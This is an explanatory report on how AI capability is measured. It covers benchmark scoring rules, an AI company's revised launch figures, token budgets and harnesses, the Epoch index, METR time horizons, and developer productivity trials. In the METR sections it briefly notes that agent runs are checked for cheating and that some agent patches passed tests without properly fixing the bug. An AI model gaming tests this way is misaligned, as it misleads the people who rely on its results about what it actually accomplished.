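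Scores on AutomationBench, the business-workflow test, depend on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each objective an agent completes, but zero if the agent breaks a guardrail. Under that rule, Astra scored 68.5% and Sol about 60%. When Artificial Analysis counted only workflows in which Astra met every objective without breaking a guardrail, the score was 41.6%. OpenAI reported almost the same score for Astra, 41.4%, and 18.1% for Sol. Astra's lead over Sol is therefore about 9 points with partial credit and 23 points in OpenAI's figures, probably because Sol often completed most of a workflow but not all of it.

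### The launch figures that changed

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post. On the afternoon of the launch, the rates on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, fell from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol. Both had returned to their original values by the next day. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and later returned to 87.8% on OpenAI's page. Astra's score on that tier stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled for a few hours.

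The FrontierMath percentages are all consistent with a test of 41 problems, in which case the ten-point swing would amount to four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some changes also helped Anthropic, whose scores on the medical test HealthBench Professional rose from 56.6% to 58.1% for Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Opus 5.

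A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.9%. These are the Provider Adapter scores at max and high effort, respectively. OpenAI says in the post that it reports the highest score at any effort level, so it could have changed the figure without rerunning the benchmark.

The explanations for Sol's score on the new ExploitBench are harder to reconcile. OpenAI raised the score from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. But in a footnote now on its page, OpenAI calls 5.5% an artifact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face. It isn't clear which figure better describes the product.

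Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to improve their marketing. They also complained that Astra's technical documentation doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because the model version, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score. None of the revisions would alter the overall judgment of Astra, but readers couldn't tell whether a revision corrected an error or came from choosing more favourable settings.

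### What a fixed budget hides

A published score can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported only small gains over GPT-5.4 on several tests, including a rise from 79.0% to 81.8% on the cybersecurity test CyberGym and from 57.7% to 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and two other coding tests, which the scores don't show. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend on AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, where time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. CyberGym alone would have made GPT-5.5 look like a minor update, although the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the budget because the tests were different.

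In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety because performance increasingly depends on the inference budget. He proposes replacing them with curves that plot performance against compute.

AISI's explanation is that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, both in AISI's cybersecurity tasks and in software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models would be most likely to outperform older ones.

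The controlled evidence comes from other models, because McFadyen and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5. Raising the budget on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points, though they used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators already allow about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. They also compared successive models task by task and found that newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, and less because they needed fewer tokens.

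Some of these gains would be hard to use where nobody can check the answers. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submitted answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most of the benchmarks.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, and that the gain per token showed no consistent trend over time. MIRI also found that the largest useful budget grows over time, which could reconcile its results with AISI's finding that newer models gain more from a larger budget. If newer models improve at the same rate per token but keep improving up to a larger budget, they will still gain more when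 an evaluator raises the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

### Why a curve says more than a number

On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score. Suppose model A scores 40% with a million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling, while model B scores 38% and gains 10. At 8 million tokens, B would lead by 68% to 55%. B would reach 60% with about 4.6 million tokens, while A would need 16 million. A chart of scores at a million tokens would rank A first, which is the wrong order for anyone with a long task.

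According to METR (2026), evaluators can report a single score at any reasonable budget if the score barely changes with spending. If the score keeps rising, they need to report either the curve of score against spending or a summary that takes the curve into account, such as the cost of reaching a given score. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index, but according to Artificial Analysis the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1.

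METR also compares an agent's curve with a person's. On most tasks today, it expects agents to do better on a small budget and people to do better on a large one. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. It is easier to relate to a hiring decision than a percentage, but it requires measuring people at several budgets too. It also has no finite value once agents match or beat people at every budget.

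ARC Prize's table of scores and costs for Astra is not a curve of this kind. The cheapest run in the standard harness also had the highest score. Reasoning effort is a setting, but the cost depends on how many turns the model takes and how much it writes. The table doesn't show what Astra would have scored if ARC Prize had stopped every run at $10,000.

### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize built its standard harness to give every company's model the same minimal interface, so that a company can't gain points by building better software around its model. This also makes weaknesses easier to see. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

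OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and sells them that way, so a harness that discards it tests a product nobody uses. Testing every model in the same harness can also put some at a disadvantage, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes it than a model trained to write everything in its notes. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features of Anthropic's own interface.

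If capability means what a system can do when it is well set up, OpenAI has the better argument on ARC-AGI-3. It says it uses both settings in its own products and that neither targets the benchmark, and ARC Prize itself ran the test that gave 99.9%. But OpenAI's ExploitBench test was less realistic, because it obtained the 100% without production safeguards, while the released Astra refuses to create working exploits. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out how dangerous a model could be, but the result doesn't show what customers can do with the released product.

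A standard harness can also remain useful after scores in the best one have become too close to distinguish models. Astra's scores across the six effort settings spanned 45 points in the standard harness and about 3 in the adapter. By mid-November, ARC Prize's results list had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all above 97%. AISI has used a low budget, capped at 2.5 million tokens, for a similar reason. METR quotes it as saying that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate time horizons.

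When measuring progress, using the same harness for both generations of a model matters more than which harness is used. ARC Prize decided to publish both results, clearly labelled, on its leaderboard. Its shorter results list still gives a single figure for each release, which is 99.95% for GPT-6.

### What a launch chart would have to disclose

A chart with comparable scores would name the harness used for every model in a row, including rivals' models, and mark any row that mixes harnesses. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could have printed 62.7% and 7.8% for the standard harness, and 99.9% on a separate line for its own harness.

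The chart would also have to show which system produced each score. OpenAI already does some of this in its footnotes. It discloses that Claude Opus 5 answered the HealthBench Professional questions that Fable 5.1 refused, and that the "Fable" scores on ExploitGym, another hacking test, come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. But the main table gives the best score at any effort level without identifying the level. The level matters to a buyer because Astra's average cost per task on the Intelligence Index runs from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at max.

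Readers also need the scoring rule, the number of tasks and an estimate of the random error. The rule should specify how many attempts the model got, whether it was told which answers were wrong, and whether partial work counted. With 20 or 41 tasks, many of the differences that companies advertise are within the random error. If some tasks may be impossible, as in the new ExploitBench, readers should see that next to the score. A dated list of revisions, with a reason for each, would meet Chen's request.

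Finally, the chart should give the budget and the cost. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range, which is expensive for long tasks. A company that doesn't want to pay to test the full range could publish scores at two budgets, one ten times the other. Readers would at least know whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

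## Combined indices and long-run trend lines

A single benchmark rarely covers enough range to show a long trend. The first two GPT models would have scored zero on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense in language. Neither test can measure how far AI came between the earlier models and the later ones. Epoch AI deals with this by combining dozens of tests into one index. METR instead collects tasks that take people from minutes to many hours, and measures their difficulty by that time.

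### How Epoch AI joins its tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score rises roughly in proportion to its capability, unless the test is so easy that the model gets everything right or so hard that it gets nothing right. A smooth curve through these three stretches is S-shaped, and they chose the logistic one:

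score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The curve becomes a straight line in log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)) = a(C − D), so each extra unit of capability raises the log-odds by a. A steep slope means the tasks are all about equally hard. Models then go from failing most tasks to solving most of them within a short range of capability, so the test saturates quickly.

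With a = 1, two models and two tests give these scores:

| | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (C = 2) | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model (C = 4) | 98% | 73% |

The models are two units apart in both columns, but their scores differ by 10 points on the easy test and 46 on the hard one.

Evaluators see only the scores and have to infer capability, difficulty and slope from them. Suppose they use the easy test to set the scale, with difficulty D = 0 and slope a = 1. The two models' capabilities then equal the log-odds of their scores on that test, which are 2 and 4 before rounding. On the hard test the log-odds are −1 and 1, so a(2 − D) = −1 and a(4 − D) = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = 1, and then D = 3. If a third model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its capability must be 3, between the other two. This method needs at least two models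 that took both tests, because one model's scores aren't enough to determine both the slope and the difficulty of the hard test.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark to match the scores as closely as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 2.65. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any steady trend over time comes from the scores.

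Epoch AI keeps adding results to the public index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks and uses a different scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on that scale in November 2025.

Artificial Analysis gives each test in its index a chosen weight, which makes the result easier to explain but harder to follow over time. Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 within days because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. In the example, an index consisting of the easy test would give the older model 88, and after a switch to the hard test it would give the newer, better model 73. Rerunning the older model on the hard test fixes this, as long as its developer still offers it. The Epoch index can account for the switch because it gives the harder test a larger D. Artificial Analysis had reached version 5 of its index by late October, when Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's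 dilemma* that companies know much better how to raise scores than anyone knows how to build meaningful tests at the frontier.

### How far benchmarks agree

Giving each model a single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of its benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories (the methods section of the same page reverses these two figures). If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same rate in their much smaller models before extra training.

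Benchmark scores share a common factor that is useful for prediction. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained 81% of the variation on average. This doesn't show that the models have one underlying ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, later AI models usually have more training compute and better algorithms, so almost any test will put GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason. Correlations may be much weaker among models released in the same few months, which are the ones a buyer chooses between.

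Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified but fell short on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images and where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. An earlier analysis by Greg Burnham, on nearly the same data, found a second factor that Burnham named "Claudiness", which means being good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. A company's position on a general index therefore depends partly on whether its models are good at the things that benchmark builders like to test.

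### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI capability in human terms. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is two hours.

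METR then runs an AI agent on every task, six times each, and looks for runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of tokens. Next it fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. A better agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 7 and β = 1, the horizon is 128 minutes. For an 80% chance the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the horizon drops to 49 minutes. If a new model raises α to 8, both horizons double.

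METR's equation closely resembles Epoch AI's. Its right-hand side can be rewritten as β(α/β − log₂ t), where β is the slope, α/β the capability and log₂ t the difficulty. Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR measures it by how long people take to complete a task. This measure makes the horizon easier to interpret, but only if the time people need is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

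The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer with no background could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

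### Estimates and doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and gave new estimates for 14 models. The first five rows of the table show five of these estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. The last row is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. That figure is based on a newer set of tasks that METR introduced in November.

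| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
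| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | not given |

The rate depends on the starting date and the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the only row below that isn't from METR, uses a different benchmark and has a language model estimate how long the tasks would take humans.

| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
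| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| METR, November 2026 tasks | recent models | 3.6 months | 10× |
| WeirdML | June 2023 to February 2026 | about 5 months | 5.3× |

The 89-day figure, which METR gives without an interval, is based on the shortest period and few models. Even the 131-day figure depends partly on the choice of tasks. METR had measured 165 days for the same period on the original tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line. METR thinks the new set is better but concedes that it measures a slightly different quantity. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives some evidence that fast doubling isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, but its human times are the least reliable of all.

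### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. This range represents about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. By May 2026, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The basic problem is that METR has too few long tasks that the best models fail. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, and once a model solves nearly everything, METR has to extrapolate the curve beyond the data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. Tasks that take people one to four hours were also scarce in METR's original set. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 and argues that solving one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon significantly. It also criticizes the selection because most of these tasks were hacking and machine-learning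 exercises, which AI companies train on heavily for commercial reasons.

Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, and many of the people fail. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all 228 tasks have no valid measured time. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

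METR's time horizon analysis treats each human task time as exact and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals by 14%, and accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

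This makes sense, because doubling every human time doubles every model's horizon and doesn't change the slope. An error that grows with task length matters more because it does change the slope. Suppose METR has the short tasks right but overestimates the length of the long ones by a factor of two. A reported rise from 1 hour to 16 would really be a rise from 1 hour to 8. That is three doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be a third longer than the reported one. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR introduces an error of this kind by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data.

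METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a curve and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, their curve is close to METR's straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's line did.

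### Steady, faster or slower

Progress on both series sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration around the same time, and a 40% acceleration in METR's series in October 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also arrived that year.

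I would put this at likely rather than certain.

 

Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations falsely detected one in 38% of simulations with steady progress. The agreement between the two series is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI lists METR's horizons among the benchmarks used in its index. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found could also have exaggerated METR's acceleration. Models crossed most of that stretch between GPT-4o, whose horizon was about 5 minutes on the enlarged task set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour, and those doublings took relatively little improvement in capability.

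Horizons have kept doubling since then, though the doublings have not been cheap in that sense. Astra's horizon of one work week, taken as 40 hours, is about 11 times that of GPT-5, which came 13 months earlier. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. If Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months is right, horizons were still growing tenfold a year in November.

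Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises linearly with capability (C), with horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. If capability rose from GPT-5's level at their average trend of 0.55 units a year, the horizon would be about 27 hours by Astra's release, or 18 to 43 hours across the trend's confidence interval. A 40-hour work week is near the top of that range. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

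A larger surprise came from tasks that models must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon on these tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra solves too much of the test for a precise estimate. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

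There may also have been a second acceleration inside Anthropic. The reference entry *Epoch AI* says Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for an internal index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, whose scores aren't comparable with the public ones. METR published a graph of this index in November, with a recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph several ways and suspects a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. The difference matters for forecasts because only a steeper slope would keep widening the gap from the earlier trend, but a handful of models is little evidence for telling the two apart.

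On the public evidence, progress on checkable tasks got faster in 2024 and had not slowed by late 2026. It is still unclear whether it sped up again in 2026.

### Algorithms and compute

An index that covers many years also lets researchers estimate how much of the gain comes from bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues write capability as C = k ln F + b, where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At constant capability, ln F can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, so the same result takes about a sixth of the computing it needed a year earlier (e^1.77 ≈ 5.9).

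The estimate is very rough. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, and the intervals run from 1 to 50. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that algorithms account for slightly more than half of the 0.55 units gained each year.

Errors in the estimates of training compute directly affect this calculation. If outsiders overestimated a new model's training compute by a factor of three but had the older models right, b would be too low by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18, which is equivalent to more than seven months of algorithmic progress. If they overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the rate would not change.

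On these figures, a company could stop enlarging its final training runs and still raise its index score at about half the usual rate. But better algorithms come from experiments that need chips, so its score might stop rising if it ran short of computing power for research.

### Whether an index inherits the faults of its tests

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, that some contain many wrong answers, and that companies and evaluators ran them with different harnesses. Splitting one benchmark into two would also double its influence on the combined index, even with no change in the models.

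Combining tests dilutes a fault that affects only one of them. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 differed only because of the harness. On a test with a slope of 1, that difference would equal 3.7 units of capability, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it would be only one of many results in a combined index.

Adding harder tests also helps with errors that compress scores near the top. Suppose that 2% of the questions in both tests from the earlier example have wrong answer keys. The gap between the two models would shrink from 2 units to 1.4 if measured by the easy test alone, but only to 1.95 if measured by the hard test. Hardly any model does well on the newest tests yet, however, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those tests are.

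Contamination and tuning don't average out if they affect many tests at once, but their effects would have to be very large to produce the whole trend. On a test with a slope of 1, a gain of 0.55 units lifts a score of 50% to about 63%. Contamination and tuning would have to add those 13 points in one year, and as much again the next, on a collection of tests that keeps changing. Much more plausibly, they account for part of the trend and perhaps part of the acceleration. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, and benchmarks are full of these tasks for the same reason. When companies turned to reinforcement learning in 2024, the index may therefore have sped up more than AI capability in general.

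One way to test an index is to see whether it predicts results that aren't part of it. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between index scores and METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the mean for every model. So the index captures something more general than a typical benchmark does. But METR's tasks were self-contained and automatically scored, so this test can't show that the index predicts performance on messier work.

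Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that combined indices do not track AI capability progress. Converting the best index score on 1 September into a METR horizon at 80% reliability gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work inside the company and 177 times Google's. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is extrapolated from the index, and the tasks being compared are very different. Even a huge ratio between the horizons would not affect the doubling time if it stayed constant. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap has been widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October.

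METR has begun to test such work directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff graded the designs and found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 nonetheless reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to draw a trend line for them yet.

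## Experiments and code reviews with coding agents

Software is probably the easiest field in which to check benchmark scores against real work. Many projects are public, programmers log every change they make, and each project has maintainers who decide whether to merge a proposed change (a patch) into the shared code. METR has timed programmers working with and without AI, and has also shown agents' patches to maintainers and asked whether they would accept them.

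### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers picked 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

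The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%.

This would have surprised anyone following the benchmarks, since the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The developers' experience may be part of the explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning tasks that take a newcomer to the project about an hour. A developer with five years on the project might need only a fraction of that time, so the AI could save them much less.

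The slowdown found in the trial is out of date, because current agents can do far longer tasks. The trial is still useful because it also found a gap between how fast the developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked. METR knows of no other study that has measured both in the same people.

### The follow-up, and the developers who stayed away

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR again randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each task, but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

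| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone, AI might have made no difference or slowed people down a little.

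METR doesn't trust the numbers, however, and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers than before turned the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants, 30 to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much without AI, and another avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

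Leaving out even a few tasks like that can make the measured saving much too low. Suppose that one task in ten is like the first developer's, with AI cutting 20 hours to two, and that developers hold back all of these. On the other tasks, AI saves the 4% that METR measured among new developers. On the logarithmic scale that METR uses for completion times, the average saving across all tasks would be 23%. This is an extreme case, and METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, but it shows that the overall saving could be much larger than 4%.

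*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses METR's own data to try to estimate the effect. Its estimates of the speed-up range from 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer, compared with about 6% overall. A combined estimate that deliberately favours the high values is 20%, which the reanalysis explicitly does not present as a best guess.

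METR (2026) found other problems that it considers less serious. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so their output wasn't equivalent. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly treats the refusals as a signal in themselves, because the keenest users will no longer serve as a control group. The refusals are good evidence of what developers expect, since people who turn down paid work on their own projects presumably expect to lose something by working without AI. They are weaker evidence that those expectations are right, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

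### A trial in which everyone has AI

METR has since piloted a design that avoids the problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) gave all participants the same task and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its later Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

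Participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and none had to work without it. The result is in hours, which avoids the problem of percentage points on a test. But it compares two models and doesn't show how either compares with no AI. It also comes from a pilot on one task, which suits agents because they can check whether a script has become faster by running it.

### What maintainers would merge

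Trials like these measure the programmer and the AI together. To assess the agent's code on its own, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the patches covered 95 of its 500 problems. The models were released between June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

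METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from, and it included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, which suggests that the decision depends a good deal on the reviewer. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even with this allowance, the merge rate averaged 24 points below the automated test score (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

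Reviewers sometimes objected to code quality, for instance because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke something elsewhere in the program, or passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. The merge rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

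The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems, so it doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on capability. One condition favored the agents: the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, though real projects would often require them.

METR also assumed that no maintainer would merge a patch that failed the tests. In a small check, the tests rejected valid work on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests among the hardest problems, so the true gap may be somewhat narrower than 24 points.

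### Whether the ratio has changed

Suppose 70% of an agent's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge half of those. The usable rate is then 35%. If 84% of the next model's patches pass, its usable rate will depend on the share of those that maintainers would merge.

| | Pass the tests | Merged, of those that pass | Usable | Growth in usable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 50% | 35% | |
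| Next model, same share | 84% | 50% | 42% | +20% |
| Next model, higher share | 84% | 60% | 50% | +44% |
| Next model, lower share | 84% | 40% | 34% | −4% |

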